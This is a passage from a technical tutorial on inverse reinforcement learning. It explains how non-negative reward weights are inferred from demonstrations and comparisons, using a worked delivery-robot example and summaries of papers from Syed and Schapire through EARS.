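1. Take the decision process without its reward, and an estimate μ̂_E of the expert's totals.
2. Choose the number of rounds T and set b = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), a number slightly below one.
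3. For a policy with totals μ, define the score of factor i as Gᵢ = [(1 − γ)(μᵢ − μ̂_E,ᵢ) + 2]/4. This rescales the gain on the factor to lie between 0 and 1.
4. Give each factor a starting weight Wᵢ = 1.
5. Begin a round, and repeat steps 6 to 9 until T rounds have passed.
6. Divide each Wᵢ by the sum of them all to get a weight vector w on the simplex.
7. Find a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for the reward w·φ.
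8. Compute or estimate its totals μ.
9. Multiply each Wᵢ by b raised to the power Gᵢ.
10. End the round.
11. Return the mixture that picks each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

Step 9 is the multiplicative update from the previous section. Because b is below one, the factors with the largest gains lose the most weight, so the factors on which the robot is doing less well count for more in choosing the next policy.

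For the delivery robot, the totals are already on a 0-to-1 scale, so the multiplication by 1 − γ drops out. Equal weights favour route C, whose largest gain is on energy saved. With T = 100, the first update moves the weights only to (0.335, 0.335, 0.330). Route C stays best for 37 rounds, until the weight on energy saved has fallen to 0.23 and route B takes over. The weights vary from round to round, but their average over all rounds approaches the opponent's best weights, just as the mixture approaches the engineer's best policy.

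Syed and Schapire prove that, with high probability, the result satisfies

V(ψ) ≥ V(expert) + v* − ε

under the true weights, provided that T and the number of demonstrations are large enough. The allowance ε also has to cover errors in planning, in estimating totals and in the assumption that the reward is linear. Against the clumsy expert, the robot is thus sure of at least 0.41 + 0.173 − ε, or 0.583 − ε. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee has no v* term and also limits the policy from above, since matching the expert prevents it from being much better.

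The required number of rounds is 9 ln k / [2(ε′(1 − γ))²], where ε′ is a third of ε if there are no other errors. It grows with ln k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k ln k. Going from three factors to the 24 of the helicopter task multiplies ln k by 2.9 and k ln k by 23. Both bounds are very conservative. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 for the robot with 95% confidence would take about 17,800 rounds of planning and 34,500 recorded runs, whereas Abbeel and Ng imitated each driver from a single recording.

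The saving concerns only the number of factors. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) studies how the number of rounds depends on the accuracy ε. It shows that the projection method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, published in 1956, which minimizes a curved function by solving a series of linear problems, each of which is here an ordinary planning task. The projection method slows down because bad policies from early rounds stay in the average. Zahavy and colleagues add "away steps" that remove them, after which halving the error takes a fixed number of extra rounds. In methods like Syed and Schapire's, halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. On a small grid and in a driving simulator, the version with away steps came closer to the expert's totals than the plain one in the same number of rounds. Its speed still depends on the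 geometry of the achievable totals, which is hard to know in advance.

### Why the game's weights are not the expert's

The game's mixture protects the robot against every non-negative weight vector, but under the true weights it is worth 0.583, less than either B (0.66) or C (0.59) alone. Someone who knew the true weights would send the robot along route B every time, but without that knowledge, choosing B risks gaining nothing on progress or energy.

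The opponent's weights, (0.469, 0.347, 0.184), give progress the largest share, while the robot's users care most about clearance. These weights would also make a poor reward function because all three routes are worth 0.602 under them, so a planner would have no reason to prefer any one. The routes tie because if one were better than the others under the opponent's weights, the engineer would use only that route, and the opponent could then usually do better by changing the weights.

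These weights don't depend on the clumsy expert, so they carry no information about what the expert wanted. Syed and Schapire's version of the game for when there are no demonstrations sets μ_E to zero. For the robot, this changes the best mixture to 12% A, 35% B and 53% C, but the opponent's weights are still (0.469, 0.347, 0.184). As long as the best mixture uses all three routes, the weights must make those routes tie, and only one vector on the simplex does so.

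In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, the algorithm similarly got the same results with no expert as with the "bad" expert who tried to hit cars. Demonstrations had more effect when the expert drove fast and was indifferent to collisions. The algorithm then drove fast too, but had 0.5 collisions per second, compared with the expert's 1.1.

If the expert is optimal for some non-negative weights, no mixture can beat the expert on every factor, and v* is zero. Every weight vector that achieves this value in the game then makes the expert's policy optimal, so it passes Ng and Russell's test. For an expert who always takes route B, these weight vectors form the same third of the simplex as before. Assuming that the expert is optimal therefore connects the weights to the expert's preferences, but many different weight vectors still fit.

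### Estimating one expert's weights

Some researchers do use these methods to estimate weights, usually in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the factors are known and only their priorities are unknown. In *Estimating Objective Weights of Pareto-Optimal Policies for Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Ikenaga and Arai (2024) start with a set of undominated policies and need to choose one that suits a particular decision-maker. Earlier methods relied on asking that person questions or having them compare policies in pairs. Ikenaga and Arai instead use IRL to estimate the weights from a recorded sequence of decisions, then rank the policies with those weights. They test the approach on a standard benchmark.

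An earlier version of their approach, from 2018, proposes weights, trains an agent on them and compares the agent's totals with the expert's. A 2022 method from Arai's group replaces the random search for new weights with Syed and Schapire's multiplicative update, and uses deep reinforcement learning to train the agent in continuous state spaces. Its developers found that it estimated weights better than the projection method or Bayesian optimization, a general technique for searching with few trials. Both methods must retrain the agent for each new guess at the weights.

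Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the repeated training. They train agents for many weight vectors in advance and record each agent's totals, then train a small neural network to predict the weights from the totals. Given a new demonstration, the network estimates the weights in under a second. To prepare the network for imperfect experts, they add unnecessary time steps to three quarters of the training examples.

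Their simplest test has ten treasures and two objectives, treasure and time. An estimate counts as correct if it falls within the range of weights for which the demonstrated treasure is the best choice. The network was correct for all ten treasures, whether the demonstrations were optimal or included one or two wasted steps. Lu and colleagues' own implementations of the 2018 and 2022 methods scored 80% and 90% on optimal demonstrations.

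Some of the ranges are wide, though. For the tenth treasure, any weight on treasure between 0.51 and 1 counts as correct, and the network estimated 0.75. A network trained to minimize squared error tends to return the average of the training weights that lead to the same behaviour, and 0.75 is close to the middle of the range. The demonstration fits 0.55 just as well, so the specific value of 0.75 comes from the weights that the researchers chose to sample in training.

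A harder test involves crossing a road to collect items, with five objectives. One of the demonstrated styles, "always safe", gives these results for optimal demonstrations:

| Weights | Time | Items | Traffic rules | Collisions | Hitting walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Lu and colleagues' network | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Projection (2018) | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
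| Multiplicative weights (2022) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The projection estimate gives collisions no weight, although the demonstrator took long detours to avoid them. The multiplicative method put at least 99% of the weight on time for all four styles in this test. Lu and colleagues' update rule may be part of the reason. It uses the raw differences in totals, without Syed and Schapire's rescaling to between 0 and 1, and an agent accumulates time steps much faster than collisions. The result is therefore weak evidence against the 2022 method as its developers ran it, but it shows how sensitive such estimates are to the units of the factors.

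The network also made mistakes. In a third test, agents collected coloured items alongside another player. For one cooperative demonstrator, the network estimated a weight of 0.07 on red items, when the true weight was 0.30. Some demonstrators in this test wanted the other player to fail, which non-negative weights alone can't represent. Lu and colleagues handled this with a separate flag that makes the agent reverse the sign of the corresponding weight.

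All the demonstrators in these tests were trained agents, so their weights were known and their behaviour was close to optimal. Lu and colleagues assume that the expert is optimal or nearly so, and that the expert's totals depend only on the expert's preferences. The second assumption rules out differences in skill, apart from the kind of mistake that the researchers add in training. For a person, we have to guess the kind of mistake, and that guess can determine which weights we infer. The clumsy expert's totals match route B's on progress and energy saved but fall 0.5 short on clearance. They fall short of route C's by 0.1 on progress, 0.1 on clearance and 0.5 on energy saved. If clumsy drivers mainly pass too close to people, this one was probably attempting B and values clearance. If they mainly waste energy, this one was probably attempting C and cares more about saving energy.

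## Weights from demonstrations: maximum likelihood

The weights inferred from the clumsy expert depended on which mistakes clumsy drivers usually make. The analyst can specify in advance how likely each mistake is by using a statistical model that gives every route, good or bad, a probability that depends on the weights. Maximum likelihood then means choosing the weights that make the recorded behaviour most probable.

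### From matched totals to choice probabilities

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the expected factor totals equal the expert's. On a real road network, many probability distributions over routes meet this requirement, and some favour certain routes without any basis in the totals. Ziebart and colleagues therefore choose the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P(r) log P(r), which measures how evenly the probability P(r) is spread over the routes r.

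To solve this problem, attach a multiplier uᵢ to the requirement for each factor i, and another, ν, to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Write μ_r for the totals of route r. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(r) is zero:

−log P(r) − 1 + u·μ_r − ν = 0.

Solving for P(r) gives

P(r) = exp(u·μ_r) / Z(u), where Z(u) = Σ_r exp(u·μ_r).

The multipliers act as reward weights. In the earlier notation, u = βw, so the probability of choosing route r is proportional to exp(β w·μ_r). With only two routes, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. At β = 10, a user with true weights (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) takes route A with probability 0.11, B with 0.60 and C with 0.30.

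If the recorded runs have average totals μ̂, the average log-likelihood is u·μ̂ − log Z(u). The slope of log Z with respect to uᵢ is the model's own expected total for factor i, so

slope for uᵢ = observed total − expected total.

A weight should rise if the expert collects more of its factor than the model predicts, and fall if the expert collects less. Because log Z is convex in the weights, any local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum, whether or not the weights are required to be non-negative.

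Suppose the designers record this user many times and start from equal weights with β = 10. Equal weights predict routes A, B and C with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.49.

| | Progress | Clearance | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed totals | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Expected under equal weights | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Difference | −0.08 | +0.18 | −0.14 |

The clearance weight therefore rises and the other two fall. The slope with respect to w is β times the difference. One multiplicative update with step size 0.2 moves the weights to (0.28, 0.47, 0.25), and the predicted share of route B rises from 25% to 52%. Further steps bring the weights to (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), where all three differences are zero.

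Non-negative weights arise from requiring the model's totals to be at least as high as the expert's, rather than equal to them. The multipliers for these one-sided requirements cannot be negative, and the solution is the maximum-likelihood fit with u ≥ 0. The fitted model matches the expert on every factor with a positive weight and matches or exceeds the expert on every factor with a weight of zero. Its value is therefore at least the expert's under any non-negative true weights.

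Maximum likelihood can fail to give finite weights when the expert never varies. For example, if the user takes route B on every run, larger weights always make that record more probable, so no finite u is best. Holding β at 10 gives (0, 1, 0), the same extreme answer as the margin rule. Analysts often subtract a small penalty on large weights, which keeps the weights finite but also influences their values.

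Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and they described each route with 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They fitted one set of weights to trips with many different destinations and then used it to predict 7,403 other trips. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 75.3% for a margin method and 72.4% for the fastest route.

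### Choosing a whole route or one step at a time

The formula above treats a route as a single choice, but a driver can also decide at each junction. An older model of these junction decisions gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × the value of the best way to continue). Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The whole-route model gives each route a probability of one third. The junction model splits the probability equally at the first turning, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each.

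The same thing happens to the delivery robot if routes A and C begin on the same path. At the first junction, the user compares B (0.66) with the better of the other two (0.59) and takes B 67% of the time instead of 60%. Only the layout of the paths differs, but an analyst who uses the wrong model will attribute its effect to the weights.

The junction model gives the whole-route probabilities if it values a junction by all the routes beyond it, not just the best one. This value is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of their rewards, called a soft maximum. But whole-route probabilities can be unreasonable too. If the map lists route B twice, once for each pavement, B's combined share rises from 60% to 75%, although nobody would regard them as different choices.

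For the taxi drivers, the choice of model mattered more for estimating probabilities than for picking a route. The whole-route model gave the actual routes about 2.9 times the probability that the junction model did, as a geometric mean. The gap was much smaller when the researchers used the junction model's weights only to find the best-scoring route, which shared 77.7% of its distance with the driver's.

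Chance events cause a more serious problem. Suppose the robot's safe route is worth 0.5, and a shortcut is worth 0.7 if a gate is open and 0 if it is shut. The gate is open half the time, and the user finds out only on arrival. Ziebart and colleagues' approximation for random outcomes weights each path by the exponential of β times its reward, multiplied by the probability of its chance events. At β = 10, it gives the successful shortcut a probability of 79% and the failed one less than 0.1%. No user could produce these probabilities, because the shortcut fails as often as it succeeds. The shortcut is worth only 0.35 on average, so a user with the same β who accounts for the odds takes it 18% of the time.

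Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the error as letting the agent pay a "log cost" for good luck. The repair, which Ziebart and others published in 2010, counts only the randomness in the agent's own actions, given what the agent knows at the time. It leads to three equations:

Q(s, a) = u·φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

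π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. The average over s′ comes before the exponential, so a lucky outcome can no longer hide an unlucky one. The fit repeats three operations:

1. Solve the equations for the current weights, working backwards from the end of the task.
2. Run the resulting policy forwards to find its expected factor totals.
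3. Change the weights in the direction of observed minus expected totals.

Gleave and Toyer show that this is still maximum likelihood when the reward is linear, provided there are enough demonstrations. In a small sample, luck with the gate also affects the observed totals. If the outcome of every action is certain and there is no discounting, multiplying the step-by-step probabilities gives the whole-route formula.

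### The same equations in econometrics

Economists had been fitting almost the same model since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. In John Rust's version, a person looks ahead and always takes the best action, but the reward for each action includes a shock that only that person can see. On a given morning, the user might avoid the square because a friend is waiting by the hill. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail, the choices an outsider observes follow exactly the three equations above. The typical size of the shocks is 1/β.

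Rawat and Rust stress that the two fields explain the randomness differently. In the economic model it comes from real rewards that the analyst can't observe, whereas in maximum-entropy IRL it comes from a built-in preference for varied behaviour. The likelihood is the same, so the recorded choices alone can't show which explanation is right. The difference matters when a robot uses the fitted weights. If the user had private reasons for taking route A, a robot that always takes B will sometimes disappoint them. If route A was a mistake, always taking B is an improvement.

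Econometrics also offers a way to avoid solving the decision process again for every guess at the weights. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller proposed using observed choice frequencies to estimate how people will behave after each action. If the reward is a weighted sum of known factors, the analyst can then compute each action's long-run factor totals once, along with a correction for the shocks, and fit the weights as in an ordinary one-step choice model. This method adds error when the data contain few choices in some states.

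### Ten pairs of drivers side by side

A recent application with non-negative weights shows that a good fit can still leave something out. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, Morales and Ferreri (2026) wanted two small single-seat vehicles to travel together so that their passengers could talk. Ten pairs of people who knew each other drove such vehicles around an office corridor while talking. The recordings total 409 minutes, about half of them with cones as obstacles.

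Most of the factors in Morales and Ferreri's reward measure how far the pair is from a preferred value, such as a certain speed or distance apart. Each difference enters the reward with a minus sign, so with a non-negative weight the pair never gains by moving away from the preferred value. Progress along the route is the only factor that adds to the reward. They set the preferred values separately and used maximum likelihood only to fit the weights.

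For each of 900 sampled moments, the planning software generated a set of possible three-second movements, and the researchers treated the one closest to the driver's actual motion as the driver's choice. A quarter of the samples came from moments below 0.6 m/s. The drivers were almost always cruising, and without enough slow moments the fit would have had no evidence about the cost of standing still. The researchers then maximized

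(1/T) Σ_t log P(choice t) − 0.001‖w‖², with every weight at least zero,

where T is the number of samples. They fixed no separate β, so the overall size of the weights measures how consistently the drivers chose.

| Weights | Mean log-likelihood | Typical probability of the driver's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted | −3.346 | 3.5% |
| Fitted, on held-out pairs | −3.360 | 3.5% |
| Equal | −3.786 | 2.3% |
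| Chance | −4.774 | 0.8% |

The last column is the exponential of the log-likelihood. Chance means picking evenly among about 118 movements, so 3.5% is a clear improvement. But equal weights already provide about 70% of the gain in log-likelihood over chance, so the choice of factors and preferred values contributed more than fitting the weights. Some of the remaining gain may come from a better overall scale rather than better proportions among the weights.

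To get the held-out result, the researchers refitted the weights ten times, each time leaving out one pair and testing on it. On a scale where 1 is the top rank and 0.5 is chance, the drivers' choices ranked at 0.898 on average and at least 0.848 for every pair. The small drop in log-likelihood suggests that the weights describe preferences the ten pairs shared.

Even so, Morales and Ferreri changed several weights before running the planner, so the log-likelihoods describe the fitted weights, not the ones the vehicles used. The fit compares movements at a single moment, so it misses problems that build up over a whole run, such as the vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place. Every sample also starts from a position that human drivers had reached, whereas the planner starts from positions its own earlier moves led to. The planner also has safety rules that no weight can override, which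 allow a move only if the vehicle can still brake without hitting anything. In 48 simulated runs, neither vehicle touched a wall or a cone.

In the clear corridor, the simulated pair spent 81% or 92% of the time in a good position for conversation, depending on the direction of travel, compared with 53% and 56% for the human drivers. The planner did better partly because it failed to reproduce the drivers' changes of formation. Every human pair switched every few seconds between a staggered formation, with the vehicles 0.65 m apart sideways, and a nearly level one, with them 1.41 m apart. The simulated pair settled at about 1.16 m and varied much less.

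No weight could have corrected this. A penalty on the difference from one preferred distance is smallest at that distance and grows on either side of it. Raising the weight keeps the vehicles closer to the compromise distance and lowering it lets them stray further, but neither creates a second preferred distance. The model would need a second formation and a rule for switching between the two, and the data don't supply that rule. Position along the route explains less than a tenth of the variation in which formation a pair was in. Morales and Ferreri accept the compromise because the staggered formation was worse for conversation.

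### A range of weights instead of one answer

Maximum likelihood returns one weight vector, even when others explain the data almost as well. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability distribution over weights:

P(w | data) ∝ P(data | w) × P(w).

The prior P(w) describes the analyst's beliefs before seeing any data. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a program explores the posterior distribution by proposing weights, solving the decision process for them and using the resulting likelihood to decide whether to move to them. The average of the visited weights can serve as the estimate. Every proposal requires solving a new planning problem, so researchers have demonstrated the approach only in fairly simple environments, as Gleave and Toyer note.

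Ramachandran and Amir's version uses the older junction model as its likelihood, with values based on the best continuation. This model treats varied choices as mistakes and has the same sensitivity to the layout of the paths.

The prior is a convenient way to impose the sign constraint. A Dirichlet distribution gives probability only to points on the simplex. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) uses a Dirichlet prior for the rewards of individual states, partly because this separates the reward from the choice sharpness. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) uses one to express a known preference among types of terrain. By contrast, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses a normal prior centred on zero, which makes negative and positive weights equally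 likely.

If a user always takes route B and never makes mistakes, a uniform prior on the simplex leaves all weight vectors that make B best equally probable. The average of these vectors is (0.23, 0.61, 0.16), which is much less extreme than the margin rule's (0, 1, 0) but still depends partly on the prior. Their spread is more informative, because a designer can see from it that the weight on clearance could be anywhere from 0.35 to 1 and that more evidence is needed.

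### Demonstrators who make mistakes

The probability models above allow for mistakes, but they assume that worse options are chosen less often. The clumsy expert violates this assumption. Suppose the expert's usual run, with totals of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, counts as a fourth route, and the expert takes it every time. Someone who chose evenly among the four routes would average 0.625, 0.5 and 0.5, which is higher on every factor. All three slopes are therefore negative at zero, and a non-negative fit returns u = (0, 0, 0), which describes an expert who has no preferences and chooses at random. If negative weights are allowed, the fitted weights instead describe an expert who dislikes progress, clearance and saving energy.

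*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* replaces the probability model with a limit on how bad each demonstrator is. For demonstrator k, the analyst declares a number ε_k and keeps every reward under which no policy beats that demonstrator by more than ε_k. In terms of weights, the condition is

w·μ(π) − w·μ_k ≤ ε_k for every policy π.

The method then keeps only the rewards that satisfy the conditions for all the demonstrators. The paper gives each state and action its own reward and constrains the rewards to the simplex, but the same inequalities work for weights on known factors.

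Under the true weights, the clumsy expert falls 0.25 short of route B. Declaring ε = 0.25 leaves about 21% of the simplex, where the weight on clearance is between 0.19 and 0.50. A higher weight would put the expert more than 0.25 behind route B. If a second person always takes route C, with a declared limit of 0.07, about 15% of the simplex remains, even though neither person ever takes the best route.

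The weights that remain depend on the declared limits. With ε = 0.2 for the clumsy expert, the weight on clearance can't exceed 0.4, so the method discards the true weights. If ε is below 0.173, no weights remain, because for any non-negative weights some route beats the expert by at least 0.173, the value of Syed and Schapire's game against the same expert. Setting the limits too high is safer but leaves a larger set of weights.

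The paper proves that, if the limits are correct, adding demonstrators never enlarges the set or removes a correct reward. It also gives two bounds on how badly any remaining reward can rate the truly optimal policy. One bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has small declared limits. The other requires no good demonstrator, only that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator with a nearly exact declared limit behaves in a way that contradicts it.

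The paper also constructs cases where the first bound is arbitrarily small but maximum-entropy IRL and a method based on ranking the demonstrators remain wrong by a fixed amount. Maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes.

The experiments show the same weakness. In one, demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, and each of them knew about only one portal. The error measure was how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the learned reward. With 20 demonstrators instead of one, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 for the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for maximum-entropy IRL. In another experiment, a language model learned from five demonstrators who could each use one arithmetic tool correctly. With the new method, its learned scores ranked the correct answer above an answer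 with at most one mistake in 70% of comparisons on average, while maximum-entropy IRL did worse than guessing, at 32%.

These demonstrators made the same mistakes consistently, which suits the new method. The grid experiment also fixed β at 1 for maximum-entropy IRL, and a different value might have improved that method's results. Choosing the limits is probably the hardest part of using the new method. The paper suggests starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data, but it offers no principled rule.

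The inequalities also allow some useless rewards. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, and requiring rewards to sum to one doesn't exclude it. The method therefore picks the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy the analyst believes is much worse, such as acting at random.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

A fixed limit on mistakes doesn't describe someone who is improving. A new user of the delivery robot may try every route before settling on a favourite, so the early trips are weak evidence of what that person wants. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what an observer can infer from a learner's actions without seeing the learner's rewards. They consider two assumptions about how the learner improves.

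The weaker assumption, "no regret", is that the learner's average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. The stronger assumption is that the learner chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β × estimated value), and that its estimates approach the true values.

| What the observer wants to learn | No-regret learner | Noisy learner with improving estimates |
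|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| Choice probabilities at a given β | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The value of every action | Impossible | Guaranteed |

An observer can easily find a no-regret learner's best action by guessing that it is whatever the learner did last time in the same situation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses exceeds the learner's own loss by at most one for each situation.

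The values of the other actions can't be recovered, as one example proves. Suppose the learner takes the same action every time. This is optimal if that action has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, but also if all the actions have the same reward. The records are identical in the two cases, so any guess must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them, however much data there is. If a user always takes route B, starting from the first day, the robot learns nothing about how much worse the other routes are.

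A noisy learner reveals more, because the frequency of each mistake shows how bad it is. The observer takes the logarithm of each action's frequency, subtracts the average logarithm and divides by β. For the robot's user, frequencies of 0.11, 0.60 and 0.30 give −0.09 for A, +0.08 for B and +0.01 for C, which are the true values of the routes minus their average. If β is known and the weights sum to one, these three numbers are enough to recover the weights (0.3, 0.5, 0.2).

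Early exploration distorts the estimate, but the distortion shrinks as the user makes more trips. Suppose the user spends 30 trips trying the routes equally and then chooses with the usual probabilities. After 100 trips, the estimated advantage of B over A is about 0.11 instead of 0.17. After 1,000 trips, it is 0.16. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general result that if the learner's total error grows like the square root of the number of steps, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error per step tends to zero.

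The bound gets worse if the learner rarely takes some of the actions. At β = 100, the robot's user would choose route C about once in 1,100 trips and route A about once in 24 million, so the observer would need a very long time to learn how bad A is. The bounds conjectured in the table don't depend on rare actions in this way. A weaker guarantee for the best action already holds when there is only one situation, because the true value of the action with the highest estimated value is below the best action's by at most twice the largest estimation error.

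The noisy learner is also a questionable model of a person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the learner would need to know exactly how good every action is to make mistakes in exactly the right proportions. Someone who avoids route A because of one bad trip years ago will have the same records as someone who has tried it often and knows it is worse.

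## Weights from comparisons

A person who never takes route A leaves no record of how bad they think it is. The designers can find out by asking whether that person would rather take A or C. They choose which options to compare, including ones that nobody would take in practice, and can use the answers without solving a decision process. But the answer to a question with two options carries at most one bit of information, so the choice of questions matters a great deal.

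### Each answer as a cut

Suppose at first that people never make mistakes. If a user prefers route x to route y, the weights must satisfy w·(μ_x − μ_y) > 0. The weight vectors that do so fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat surface through the origin. Compared with A, route B gives up 0.4 of progress and 0.3 of energy saved and gains 0.7 of clearance, so a preference for B means

0.7w₂ > 0.4w₁ + 0.3w₃.

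This leaves 45% of the simplex. If the user also prefers B to C, 33% remains, and a preference for C over A reduces that to 30%. The true weights (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) are in that 30%, but so is (0, 1, 0), which gives no weight to progress or energy. Without the sign constraint, (−0.5, 1, 0) also gives the ranking B, C, A, with values of 0.65, 0.20 and −0.25.

The order of the questions matters even here. A user who prefers B to C and C to A must prefer B to A, so those two answers alone leave only 30% of the simplex, and asking about A and B afterwards adds no information.

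A linear program can find weights that agree with all the answers. It looks for a w that satisfies

w·(μ_x − μ_y) ≥ ε for every answer "x over y", w ≥ 0, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1,

where ε is a small positive number that rules out ties. If the answers contradict each other, no such w exists, and the program has to allow violations and minimize their total. When many weight vectors qualify, solvers often return one at a corner of the region. Asking for the largest possible gap between preferred and rejected routes doesn't help, because for the ranking B, C, A it selects (0, 1, 0) again. A central point is a less extreme choice. The average of the remaining weights is (0.21, 0.63, 0.16).

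*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) points out that a single well-placed cut can, by luck, align the average of the remaining weights perfectly with the true weights while leaving the learner very uncertain. It therefore scores each remaining candidate on its agreement with the true weights and averages the scores, so a wide spread lowers the result.

### Questions about imagined outcomes

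Shi and Knox base a reward-design process on such cuts. Before fitting any weights, the designers list the task's objectives and ask why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimize time". They then find measurable quantities for these objectives and draw a graph of which quantities cause which. An algorithm picks the minimum-cost set of quantities that accounts for the rest, which removes duplicates that would otherwise split the weight between them.

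The fitting starts from a cube in which every weight lies between 0 and 1. Each question should split the remaining region through its centre, so the two options should tie under the weights there. For the delivery robot, the first centre is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Routes A and B tie at that point, so comparing them is a good first question, and either answer halves the cube's volume.

One choice for the next centre is the analytic centre, the point that maximizes the product of its distances to all the region's walls. After "B over A" it is (0.34, 0.74, 0.37), or (0.23, 0.51, 0.26) when scaled to sum to one. No two real routes tie at this point, but the designers can make up two that do. They might ask whether the user prefers 0.22 more progress or 0.10 more clearance. Someone with the true weights values these at 0.066 and 0.050 and chooses progress. That answer leaves 18% of the simplex and finally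 rules out (0, 1, 0). Asking about B and C instead would have left 33%.

The number of questions grows like n log κ, where n is the number of factors and κ is n times the size of the starting box divided by the permitted error. For three factors, cutting the permitted error from 0.01 to 0.001 raises n log κ by only 40%. Shi and Knox mention a different centre, based on volume, which removes more of the region per question and suits cases where answers are hard to get. They report no experiments.

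Their method also ensures that the answers never conflict, because either answer to each question leaves some weights in the region. The answers can still be wrong, though, and questions that divide the region close to the true weights tend to be the hardest to answer correctly. In the made-up question, the options differ by only 0.016 in value, so a user with a choice sharpness of β = 10 picks progress just 54% of the time. Multiplying both amounts by four raises this to 65%. One wrong answer permanently removes the true weights from the region, and no later contradiction can reveal the mistake.

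*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) also uses cutting planes on error-free answers and lets people call two outcomes equal. Its cutting-plane method works well in practice but doesn't guarantee in advance how many questions it will need. The paper also presents a slower "sieving" method that provably converges to the user's weights, and a hybrid of the two that outperforms both.

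### Rewards specified without running the environment

Imagined outcomes are especially useful when real ones are costly or dangerous to produce. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a system that learns the reward without running the environment. Two language models, playing a stakeholder and a facilitator, discuss the task and write a small set of reward factors as Python functions, with a guessed range for each factor's total. EARS then draws imagined totals at random from those ranges and asks for preferences between pairs of them.

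For error-free answers, EARS fits the weights with a linear program, following *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024). Each weight can be between −1 and 1. EARS needs negative weights because its factors can include harms, such as the share of a population in critical condition, and the signs of the weights aren't fixed beforehand. It therefore has to use some questions to learn the signs. If two imagined outcomes differ in only one factor, the answer shows whether that factor is good or bad. With non-negative weights, the designers already know the answer to such a question, so they don't need to ask it.

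EARS chooses the next question by scoring pairs of options. For each pair, it finds the smallest and largest difference in reward under any weights that agree with the answers so far. If the difference is positive under some of these weights and negative under others, the score is the largest difference minus the smallest. Otherwise it is zero. On the robot's simplex, before any answers, the difference between B and A runs from −0.4 to 0.7, for a score of 1.1. Routes B and C score 0.9, and A and C score 0.6. Once the user has preferred B to C and C to A, the question about A and B scores zero. Doubling the gap between two imagined outcomes doubles the score, although the answer rules out exactly the same weights. EARS also limits each pair to differences in at most two factors, on the untested assumption that people find such pairs easier to judge.

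Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the system on pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two true reward functions for each task. In the version closest to practical use, a language model read a description of the goals and then labelled the pairs. They compared this with a language model that wrote a reward function directly from the same description. Scores measure how well the learned reward ranks 500 real trajectories. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the true ranking, and 0 means no relation.

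| True reward | Direct, realistic description | EARS, realistic description | Direct, detailed description | EARS, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin: reduce health risks | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: reduce cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Pandemic: steady, light restrictions and few critical cases | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic: maximize mean speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

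The improvement is largest where direct prompting did badly. On the remaining two rewards, one for the pandemic and one for traffic, EARS reached only 0.32 and 0.20 even with the detailed description. With the realistic description, it did worse than direct prompting on the traffic reward.

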